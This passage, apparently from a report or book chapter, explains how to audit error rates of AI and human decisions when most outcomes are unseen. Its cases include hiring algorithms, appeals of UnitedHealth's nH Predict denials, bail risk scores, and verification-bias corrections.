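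The truth here was whether an applicant would receive an offer and accept it, which is again what both algorithms had learned to predict. But this was a simulation, and the firm had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. The researchers inferred how those people would have fared from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, using methods that a later section explains. This is the selective labels problem again. The estimates would overstate the algorithms' performance if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that are missing from the data.

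Li and colleagues have some evidence that strict recruiters weren't spotting hidden weaknesses in applicants. The recruiters saw little besides the résumés, and the firm assigned applicants to them at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters later did no better than those who got past lenient ones. For a small group of employees, the algorithms' scores also matched later performance ratings and promotions better than those of a model that imitated the recruiters.

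Software can also lead recruiters to different finalists by interviewing applicants instead of scoring their résumés. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, randomly divided about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job between two processes. In one, recruiters chose finalists with the help of an automated résumé score. In the other, an AI system invited applicants to an interview of up to 45 minutes, and recruiters chose finalists from its reports. Each process sent 35 people to a final interview with a human who didn't know which process they had come through. The pass rate was 54% for finalists from the AI process and 34% for the others.

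Although there were 37,000 applicants, this result is based on 70 people. The percentages correspond to 19 passes against 12. The gap of 20 percentage points could be due to chance, since its standard error is 12 points. Passing a final interview is also a stand-in for job performance that favours the AI process, because people who do well in one interview tend to do well in another, whether or not they are good at the job. The employer was micro1, which sells the AI interviewer and employs two of the four researchers.

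The same study illustrates how researchers can end up treating an AI's judgment as ground truth. The AI rated 21% of the applicants it interviewed as unfamiliar with at least one of the three skills the job required. Aka and colleagues treat this as evidence that many applicants exaggerate on their résumés, and some surely do. But nobody tested the applicants' skills in another way, so the AI may have misjudged an unknown number who did have the skill. These would be the mistaken rejections that an auditor is looking for.

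### Following applicants to other employers

A rejected applicant may still do well at another employer, and websites such as LinkedIn show her later jobs. Five months after the experiment, Aka and colleagues looked up the profiles of about 3,400 applicants. Of those who had passed the AI interview, 23% had found a new job, compared with 18% of those with the highest résumé scores in the other process, a statistically significant difference.

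But people who completed the AI interview but failed it found jobs at nearly the same rate as those who passed, and the small difference was not significant. This comparison is more relevant to an audit of mistaken rejections, and it gives little sign that the AI rejected the right people. The AI's advantage over résumé screening may come partly from who was willing to sit through the interview, since only about a quarter of those invited completed it. Applicants who didn't complete it found jobs less often, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference is significant.

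Avery and colleagues had a better basis for comparing an AI with recruiters. They looked up the 1,019 applicants on LinkedIn after a year and found about 80%. Because they included low scorers, range restriction did not weaken the correlations as it does when an employer follows only the people it hired. The table shows how much more common each outcome was, in percentage points, among applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

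| Outcome on LinkedIn after a year | Higher AI score | Higher recruiter score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, among people unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The recruiters' score predicted only the first outcome to a statistically significant degree. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because some applicants may have held their senior title before they applied.

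The AI's score predicted who would find a new job or role better than the recruiters' score did, but neither predicted it well. About 44% of the applicants found one, and the AI's score explained 2% of the variation in who did, compared with 0.6% for the recruiters'. With both scores in the same model, the difference between them for this outcome fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

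The recruiters' scores also showed signs of carelessness. A recruiter who liked an applicant's first answer tended to like all the others. The recruiters' scores for different answers had correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI's. Their scores became less predictive later in the day.

Finding a new job is a rough measure of ability. It also depends on contacts, money, luck and other employers' opinions, and somebody who stayed in a good job counts as a failure. If other employers share the recruiters' prejudices, a biased recruiter will appear to predict well, because the people she marks down will struggle to find work elsewhere. If that happened here, the AI's lead over the recruiters is more impressive.

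The stand-in could also make the AI look more accurate than it is. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the platform that supplied the AI, so some of these applicants may have been assessed by the same software when they applied elsewhere. A high score would then have helped them get the job it seemed to predict. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know which software the later employers used.

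Finally, some good applicants drop out before anyone scores them. Avery and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group only to click a link if they were still interested, and 85% did. Of those invited to a recorded interview instead, 40% completed it. Among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the interview. The employer had not rejected the applicants who dropped out, so an audit of its rejections would not find them.

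## Why is the share of successful appeals not the error rate?

Rejected job applicants seldom know enough to object, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal, and usually has a doctor who recommended the treatment. Appeals therefore look like a ready-made audit of insurers' decisions, and they are the basis of an alleged "90% error rate" for an AI tool used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, Potter (2026) points out that people were still sharing the 2023 allegation as breaking news in September 2026.

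### Where the 90% comes from

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, who was 91, fell at home in Wisconsin and broke his leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth. The US government pays private insurers to run these plans, which mostly cover older people, as an alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, saying more days were "not medically necessary". His family appealed and lost. They say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died in July 2023.

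His estate and that of another patient sued. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that UnitedHealth cut off care based on a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients, and estimates how long the patient will need care. They also allege that the company knows the tool has a 90% error rate. The figure seems to come from a later paragraph, where the plaintiffs state "upon information and belief" that appeals reverse over 90% of denials. Lawyers use this phrase for something their clients believe but can't yet prove.

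The complaint's 90% figure can't refer to all denials, because the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 times, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. At least 0.18% of denials would then be wrong, but the true share could be almost anything above that.

The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of a different market, the plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, so it doesn't describe Medicare Advantage either. Appeals are far more common in Medicare Advantage, though still rare.

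UnitedHealth denies the allegation. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company says that the 90% figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general, including those of other insurers. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which both sides prepared, it says that physicians, not AI, made the decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need. A judge has dismissed most of the claims. The rest depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The plaintiffs have proposed a trial in September 2027. The company has also had to hand over internal documents in the case, which a later section covers.

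Even if 90% of appealed denials were reversed, that would not be the tool's error rate. The tool also makes predictions for patients whose care the insurer covers, and those patients have no denial to appeal. If physicians make the final decision, some of the mistakes are theirs, not the tool's.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) also alleges that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, and either defaults or agrees to pay. The company denies this as well. If this is true, it further weakens the plaintiffs' inference, because some appeals succeeded only because UnitedHealth chose not to contest them.

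### What a random sample found

Data from 2019 allow a comparison between appeals and a random check. Most of the disputes concern prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. The health policy organisation KFF compiles the figures that insurers report to the government. According to its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denied requests in 2019, and insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore overturned about 6 in every 100 denials.

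The random check came from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. The inspectors asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, to list every denial issued between June 1 and June 7, 2019. They drew 250 prior authorization denials at random from the lists, whether or not anyone had appealed, and 247 were suitable for the study. Specialists in Medicare's rules reviewed each file, and a physician also reviewed those where medical need was in dispute.

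The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8.9% to 19.3%.

| Of every 1,000 prior authorization denials in 2019 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Patients or doctors appealed | 75 |
| Insurers overturned after an appeal | 60 |
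| Request met Medicare's rules (random sample) | 133 |
| Request met the rules and the insurer reversed the denial within three months (random sample) | 28 |

Treating the 80% success rate of appeals as the error rate would have overstated the error rate about sixfold, or between fourfold and ninefold given the sample's margin of error. Appeals also missed most of the mistakes. Even if all 60 overturned denials were among the 133 wrong ones, appeals would have caught fewer than half. The inspectors found that insurers had reversed only 28 of the 133, about a fifth, within three months.

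The gap between 60 and 28 has several possible causes. The first two rows cover all insurers for a whole year, while the others cover 15 insurers for one week. Some appeals take longer than three months. KFF counts an appeal as successful even if the insurer only partly reversed the denial. A doctor who appeals can also send new documents, so an insurer may overturn a denial that was correct on the evidence it originally had.

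But new documents don't prove that the first decision was reasonable. One insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with endometrial cancer. Her doctor sent more information, appealed and won five weeks after the original request. The inspectors' physicians concluded that the original request had contained enough evidence.

Every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed was reversed, but people appealed few of the wrong denials. The figures imply that roughly 8 to 11% of unappealed denials were wrong, compared with up to 80% of appealed ones. Patients and doctors seem to have been good at choosing which denials to appeal, so the success rate of their appeals is a poor guide to how many of the other denials were wrong.

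The 13% is also an imperfect measure of the error rate. Insurers were allowed to add their own criteria, and the government's guidance was too vague for the inspectors to say which criteria were unacceptable. For example, one insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first, which Medicare's rules don't require. The inspectors counted the request as meeting Medicare's rules, but they couldn't say whether the insurer had broken any by refusing it. New federal rules for 2024 plans limited insurers' use of such criteria, so the error rate may have changed since.

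If the review procedure biased the estimate, it probably made it too low. One physician could confirm that a denial was justified, but a panel of three had to agree before the review found that the patient had needed the treatment. This guards against wrongly faulting insurers more than it guards against missing wrongful denials.

The 13% comes from a sample that mixed decisions by people with automated ones, and the inspectors did not estimate separate rates, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict or for AI. Stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities, the kind of care at issue in the lawsuit, were prominent among the wrong denials, but the sample contained too few such stays to calculate a rate for them.

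### The widest possible range

These sources include no comparable random sample for more recent years, but they do include data on appeals. According to KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

Out of 1,000 denials, then, insurers overturned about 93 and upheld about 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. Suppose that the appeals were all decided correctly. If all 885 of the remaining denials were right, the error rate was 9.3%. If all of them were wrong, it was 97.8%. In general:

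lowest possible error rate = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed

highest possible error rate = lowest possible error rate + share never appealed

The width of the range equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 88.5 percentage points. The range narrows only if people appeal a larger share, and it does so slowly. Knowing the success rate more precisely would not narrow it. Adding appeals from earlier years would not either, because each year also brings a much larger number of denials that nobody appealed. The table assumes that the success rate stays at 80.7%.

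| Share of denials appealed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (as in 2024) | 9% | 98% |
| 23% | 19% | 96% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |

The roughly 470,000 appeals of 2024 thus leave a range of nearly 90 percentage points for the error rate, compared with about ten for the inspectors' 247 randomly chosen files. The inspectors' range accounts for sampling error and could occasionally miss the true rate, while the range from appeals covers every possible result among the unexamined cases. Even so, an auditor with a limited budget would learn far more about the error rate from a few hundred random files than from another hundred thousand appeals.

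The true error rate was near the bottom of the range in 2019, but it can be much higher. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them. People may not appeal because the decision was right, or because they didn't understand it or had given up, and the number of appeals doesn't show which. A later section covers methods that narrow the range by adding evidence or assumptions about the unexamined cases.

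The range could be even wider, because appeals can go wrong too. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, damaged an artery in her leg in August 2023, and surgeons immobilised the leg with a metal frame. UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care after about two weeks. On September 27 an independent review organisation ruled that ending the care was not appropriate. UnitedHealth refused again, and on October 10 the same organisation agreed with the refusal. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, she still couldn't walk and needed another operation before she could. An auditor who treats appeal rulings as the truth would count the first refusal as wrong and the second as right. Both rulings may have been correct, but the auditor would have to review her medical file to tell. Appeals were a much worse guide for the DNA exonerees, since all their convictions were mistaken and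 courts had reversed only 14% of them.

Success rates also depend on how the appeals process works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers' decisions on non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in Affordable Care Act plans. Of the three markets, only Medicare Advantage requires an automatic outside review when an insurer upholds a denial on appeal. The health department's inspectors have suggested that this requirement may make insurers look harder at their own denials, so the higher rate doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers make the most mistakes.

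A high success rate can be a sign that an insurer corrects its mistakes. Suppose two insurers each make 50 wrong denials among the 100 that people appeal. One reverses all 50 and has a success rate of 50%, while the other reverses only ten of them and has a success rate of 10%. If a lower success rate counted as better, the second insurer would rank higher because it corrected fewer of its errors.

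For 2025, new federal rules require insurers to publish the percentage of denials they overturn on appeal, but not how many appeals they received. Without the share of denials that people appealed, nobody can calculate even the widest possible range for the error rate. KFF notes that an insurer reporting a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### Which errors nobody reports

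Complaints, lawsuits, incident databases and press investigations depend on somebody noticing an error and acting on it. In insurance, patients know about the refusal but often don't know that software was involved. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth rarely shows nH Predict's reports to patients or doctors, and that staff refuse requests for them, saying the information is proprietary. The company denies this. If the allegation is true, a patient could complain about the refusal without anyone recording a complaint about AI.

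Objecting also takes time, money and knowledge, which sick people often lack. When UnitedHealth refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's rehabilitation after open-heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won within a few days. When it refused inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Perry, his wife, a physician, called the company, which eventually approved a stay. Jackie Martin didn't appeal and, according to the complaint, died three days after going home. We can't infer from any count of appeals whether UnitedHealth was right to refuse him.

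The random sample weakly suggests that wrong denials are reversed more often when professionals dispute them. The inspectors also looked at payment denials, which leave the hospital or doctor unpaid for treatment already given. They estimated that 18.1% of these were wrong, and that insurers had reversed about a third of the wrong ones within three months, compared with a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials. Hospitals have billing departments that routinely dispute denials. But both fractions are based on a small number of cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

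Comparing companies by their number of complaints is risky because some companies' customers are more likely to object than others'. In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of the denials by Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of those by CVS Health. If the two had made the same number of mistakes, CVS would probably have had many more on record. Similarly, an AI tool whose users include many lawyers may generate more incident reports than a worse tool whose users don't know where to complain.

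Lawsuits and press investigations are even more selective, because lawyers and reporters look for serious harm and sympathetic victims. They are most useful for showing how a system works. Much of the complaint against UnitedHealth draws on reporting by the news site STAT, including the allegation that managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected. UnitedHealth denies this too. If true, the allegation would help explain how a faulty prediction could become a refusal, which successful appeals cannot explain, but it would not show how many refusals were wrong.

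Official audits can have the same bias when they aim to find as many errors as possible. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency running Medicare consider concentrating its audits on types of treatment with a history of wrongful denials. That is a sensible way to find and correct mistakes, but such an audit will find a higher share of errors than exists among all denials. The agency already reviewed samples of denials every year but did not calculate an error rate from them.

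Finally, some errors benefit the person affected, who then has no reason to appeal. If an insurer pays for a treatment it should have refused, neither the patient nor the doctor will appeal. A job applicant whom software overrated won't ask for a review, and a defendant whom a judge released by mistake won't complain about the risk score. If these errors come to light, it is usually because they harm someone else. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that six employers had sued UnitedHealth for allegedly approving improper claims. Their health plans are self-insured, so the employers pay for the care.

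The inspectors sampled only denials, so they could not detect wrongful approvals either. Insurers approved 48.7 million Medicare Advantage requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, there would be 487,000 errors, slightly more than the number of appealed denials.

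## How can errors be estimated when most outcomes are unseen?

Appeals alone could only place the share of insurance denials that were wrong within a range of nearly 90 percentage points, because they gave no information about denials that nobody appealed. An auditor can narrow the range by making assumptions about the unseen cases or by gathering evidence about them. Making assumptions takes less work, but they can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing bail outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

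### One problem with two names

Medical researchers and computer scientists came to this problem separately. Medical researchers call it verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which compares human decisions with algorithms' predictions in areas such as criminal justice and health care.

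In both cases, whether an outcome becomes known is related to the outcome itself. Patients with biopsy results tend to be sicker than those without, and released defendants, whose court attendance can be observed, tend to be more reliable than those in jail. Schubert and colleagues, who studied the untested heart patients, call the two problems closely related, and a remedy for one can often be adapted to the other.

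An auditor could still learn from a later test whether an untested patient is ill, but no test can show whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

### Reweighting the checked cases

Suppose an AI examines 1,000 patients and flags 200 as possibly ill. Doctors test 180 of the flagged patients and find that 90 are ill. They also test 80 of the 800 unflagged patients, and 8 of those are ill.

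Among the tested patients, the AI flagged 90 of the 98 who were ill, a sensitivity of 92%. But doctors tested nine in ten flagged patients and only one in ten unflagged ones, so most of the illness that the AI missed is probably among people nobody tested. The correction by Begg and Greenes estimates how much there is:

1. Half of the tested flagged patients were ill (90 of 180). If the same is true of all 200 flagged patients, 100 of them are ill.
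2. One in ten of the tested unflagged patients was ill (8 of 80). If the same is true of all 800, 80 of them are ill.
3. That makes 180 ill patients, of whom the AI flagged 100. The corrected sensitivity is 100/180, or 56%.

Specificity, by contrast, rises from 44% among the tested patients (the AI left 72 of 162 healthy ones unflagged) to 88% after the correction (720 of 820). Without the correction, the AI appears to catch nearly all ill patients but raise many false alarms, whereas the corrected figures suggest that it misses almost half of the ill patients and raises few false alarms.

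The method is called reweighting because each tested patient stands in for untested patients with the same AI result. A tested patient counts ten times if the AI had not flagged them and about 1.1 times if it had.

This correction works only if tested and untested patients with the same AI result are equally likely to be ill. Suppose the doctors picked the 80 unflagged patients who looked sickest. The rate of 10% would be too high for the other 720. If only 1% of those were ill, the AI would have missed about 15 ill patients rather than 80, and its true sensitivity would be 87%. The uncorrected figure of 92% would be five points too high, and the corrected figure would be 31 points too low.

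If the doctors recorded why they ordered each test, an auditor can reweight the results within smaller groups. Suppose 100 of the unflagged patients had symptoms, and doctors tested 60 of them and found 7 ill. Of the 700 without symptoms, they tested 20 and found 1 ill. The estimate is now about 12 ill patients with symptoms and 35 without, which gives a sensitivity of 68%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the same idea to prostate screening, grouping men by their results on three screening tests.

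However, the estimate of 35 ill patients without symptoms comes from a single patient who tested positive. If that patient had been healthy, the estimated sensitivity would have been 90%. Dividing the patients into smaller groups makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer known cases in each group.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a published corrected estimate can depend heavily on a single case. In one study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of the 435 participants received the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no woman with a negative test was found to be ill. Finding one such woman would have lowered the figure to 70%. A much larger study of a heart scan found 32 patients whom the scan had missed, and finding 25 or 40 instead would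 have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only about three percentage points.

They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected estimates were right on average, but they varied between simulations as much as they would in a fully verified study of 100 people. An auditor should therefore check how many missed cases the estimate is based on rather than how many patients took part.

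Reweighting fails if some kinds of case are never checked. If doctors test one in ten patients of a certain kind, an auditor can count each tested patient ten times, but this is impossible if they test none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are to be expected when experts decide whose outcomes become visible, because the experts are trying to predict those same outcomes. If every judge detains defendants with a certain record, reweighting the released defendants cannot show how the detained ones would have behaved.

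### Setting limits on the unseen cases

Decision-makers also see things that nobody records. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who never release young defendants with gang tattoos. If the tattoos predict crime but don't appear in the data, an auditor who assumes that jailed young defendants would have behaved like released ones will underestimate the danger of releasing the jailed ones.

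An auditor who suspects something like this can calculate a range instead of a single figure. With no assumptions, the range is as wide as the one from appeals. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the AI's sensitivity could be as low as 11%, if all 720 untested unflagged patients were ill and none of the 20 untested flagged patients were, or as high as 93% in the opposite case.

A limit on how much the tested and untested patients can differ narrows the range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) applies the limit to the odds of the outcome, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. One in ten of the tested unflagged patients was ill, so their odds are 1 to 9. If the odds for the untested unflagged patients are between half and twice that, between 5% and 18% of them are ill. Applying the same limit to the flagged patients gives a range for the AI's sensitivity.

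| Largest allowed difference in odds between tested and untested patients | Lowest possible sensitivity | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| Factor of 2 | 41% | 69% |
| Factor of 3 | 34% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 11% | 93% |

The top row is the Begg and Greenes correction, so the table also shows how much of its apparent precision comes from its assumption.

The auditor has to choose the limit from knowledge of how doctors select patients, because the test results can't show which row is right. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose outcomes are known for 250 of 1,000 people, and half of those 250 are ill. A tool that calls everyone ill and a tool that calls everyone healthy each make 125 mistakes among those 250. If the other 750 are all ill, the first tool makes 125 mistakes in total and the second makes 875. Mansouri uses an example like this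 to show that historical records alone can't establish which of two models is better.

Sometimes even the widest range is enough to answer the auditor's question. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed whether the officer or the AI was right. If the officer had refused an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The uncertainty in comparing officers with the AI therefore depends on how many applications the officers refused that the AI would have approved.

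A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how this can work. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail decisions with the recommendations of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. In the 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge demanded cash bail from 89 people whom the tool would have released without it. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail. But the judge also released 195 people without cash bail when the tool would have demanded it, and court records show how they behaved. If more than 142 of these 195 caused no trouble, the tool made more mistakes than the judge, even if it was right about all 89 people in the first group.

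Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by adding hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation. They concluded that following the tool alone would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. Their comparison treats demanding bail unnecessarily as equally serious to releasing somebody who then misses court or commits a violent crime. The tool recommended bail in 36% of the 943 cases and the judge demanded it in 25%, so the tool would do badly on this measure if most people behave well after release.

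*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows when an auditor can identify a better decision rule without knowing the missing outcomes. It studies the frontier between accuracy and fairness. A rule is on this frontier if no other rule is more accurate for one group of people without being less accurate for the other group or less fair. A rule is fairer here if it selects more similar shares of the two groups.

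Their method assumes that the existing rule was right about every unseen case. Suppose a tool predicts that 1,000 defendants with a certain record will miss court. Judges release 700 of them, and 550 of those come to court. Even if all 300 jailed defendants would have missed court, the tool was wrong about 550 people. The opposite prediction would have been wrong about only 450, the 150 released defendants who missed court and the 300 who were jailed. The opposite prediction therefore makes fewer errors, whatever the jailed defendants would have done.

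The economists prove that if some alternative beats the existing rule under this generous assumption, one particular alternative is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. This could help in a discrimination case, where a court may ask whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory method. But if no alternative beats the existing rule, the rule may be good, or there may be too few known outcomes to show that it is bad. The proof requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of case. The economists have not yet applied the method to real data.

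### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Unrecorded facts are less of a problem when similar cases reach different decision-makers by chance. If one judge releases more people than another, the lenient judge's records show what happened to some defendants the strict judge would have jailed.

Suppose two groups of judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judges release 830 people, of whom 130 miss court. The strict judges release 760, of whom 116 miss court. By jailing 70 more people, the strict judges prevented 14 missed court dates. About 56 of those 70 people, or 80%, would therefore have come to court if released. This estimate assumes that the strict judges would also have jailed everyone the lenient judges jailed. It can't identify which 56 people would have come to court, and it leaves out defendants whom both groups would have jailed.

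Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of variation to compare judges with an algorithm in New York City. Their data covered 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next most lenient fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

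Their method, called contraction, starts with the people whom the lenient judges released and removes some of them on paper:

1. Of every 1,000 defendants, take the 829 whom the most lenient judges released. The records show whether each of them came to court.
2. Rank these 829 by the algorithm's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the 66 with the highest estimated risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 763, the number that the next group of judges released.
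4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 763, and compare the total with that of the stricter judges.

The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient ones. The algorithm would have had 20.1% fewer if it had jailed as many people as the stricter judges did. It could have matched the stricter judges' reduction by jailing 28 more people per 1,000 than the most lenient judges, instead of 66 more.

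The comparison uses only defendants who were released, so nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. But the comparison depends on several conditions, some of which the researchers could test.

The groups of judges must hear similar cases. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not seem to vary with the leniency of the judge. The judges must also differ enough in leniency, and they did. The strictest fifth had a release rate 22.3 percentage points lower than the most lenient fifth.

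The method also assumes that the lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting danger signs that nobody recorded. They had already jailed 171 of the 1,000 defendants before the algorithm removed anybody, so their skill could make the algorithm look better than it is. The researchers checked this by training a second model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right. They would have been too optimistic if the lenient judges had this skill, because the model would have been trained on unusually safe people.

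Finally, the judges and the algorithm must have the same goal. A judge who worries about violence may jail someone who would certainly have come to court. The researchers found that an algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for violent crime, which makes it less likely that a difference in goals explains the judges' apparent errors.

Contraction can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judges did, so it can't show what would happen if an algorithm released someone they had jailed. To study that, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They estimated that an algorithm making all the decisions could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

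The researchers then repeated the calculation under the worst-case assumption that everyone the lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates fell to about 14%, and the reduction in jailing to about 19%. Most of the reduction in missed dates comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their behavior is on record. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants, judges had released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

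This is consistent with the Dane County result because the New York comparison held the number of people in jail constant, while the Dane County tool recommended bail more often than the judge demanded it. The New York algorithm also learned complex patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Dane County tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a fixed formula based on age and nine facts about a person's criminal history.

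Later researchers have made the comparison more formal. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that others have extended it to immigration detention. D'Amour notes that combining the records of two decision-making systems can give a narrower range than contraction, which uses only the more lenient system. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

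One proposed shortcut is to treat agreement between experts as the truth. If many decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the auditor assumes they were right. This covers cases that reweighting can't, but experts can agree and still be wrong, as psychiatrists were about most of the patients New York transferred after the Baxstrom ruling.

Comparisons between judges may also become harder as institutions automate decisions. Judges differ in how lenient they are, but a single AI system that rejects everyone below a fixed score applies the same cutoff to every case. No one just below the cutoff gets through, so there are no lenient decisions to learn from. An institution that wants to know about its rejections then has to vary its decisions deliberately.

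### Checking cases at random

A random check removes the need to assume anything about why some cases have known outcomes, because the auditor chooses the cases by lot.

The number of cases needed depends mostly on how precise the answer has to be. For a large set of decisions, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate, and d is the margin of error on either side. The factor 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true rate about 95% of the time. If the expected error rate is 13%, as among the insurance denials of 2019, and the auditor wants an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.0004, or about 1,090 cases. A margin of five points requires about 175 cases, and one point requires about 4,350.

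The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. About 1,090 cases are enough whether an insurer has 50,000 denials or four million. These figures hold only if reviewers judge each case correctly. If they make mistakes, the auditor also has to correct for their sensitivity and specificity, which widens the margin of error.

Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If 0.3% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen cases include no wrong ones is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 1,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. For four million decisions, a rate of 0.3% would mean 12,000 errors.

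A simple random sample may include few of the cases that matter most. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 concern people with disabilities. A random sample of 750 would include only about 38 of those 500. An auditor can instead draw 250 cases from this group and 500 from the rest, a method called oversampling. Say she finds 50 errors among the 250 and 10 among the 500.

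Adding these up gives 60 errors in 750 cases, or 8%, which is far too high because the sample overrepresents the group with more errors. The auditor has to apply each group's error rate to its real size. The 500 decisions about people with disabilities include about 100 errors at a rate of 20%, and the other 9,500 include about 190 at a rate of 2%. The total is about 290 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2.9%.

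This uses the same arithmetic as the Begg and Greenes correction. But here the auditor chose the cases at random within each group, so she knows every case's chance of selection and doesn't have to guess what a doctor or judge had noticed.

Auditors can save a lot of work by choosing which outcomes to recover. Mansouri took loans whose repayment was known, hid some of the outcomes, and tested which were most worth recovering. The most useful were those that remained very uncertain under the assumed limit and would change the estimate most if known. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way typically removed 61% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

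But that calculation still relies on the assumed limit for every case that stays hidden. If the limit is wrong, targeted checks may never reach the cases that would reveal the error. A sensible compromise is to give every case some chance of being checked, with a higher chance for the most informative cases.

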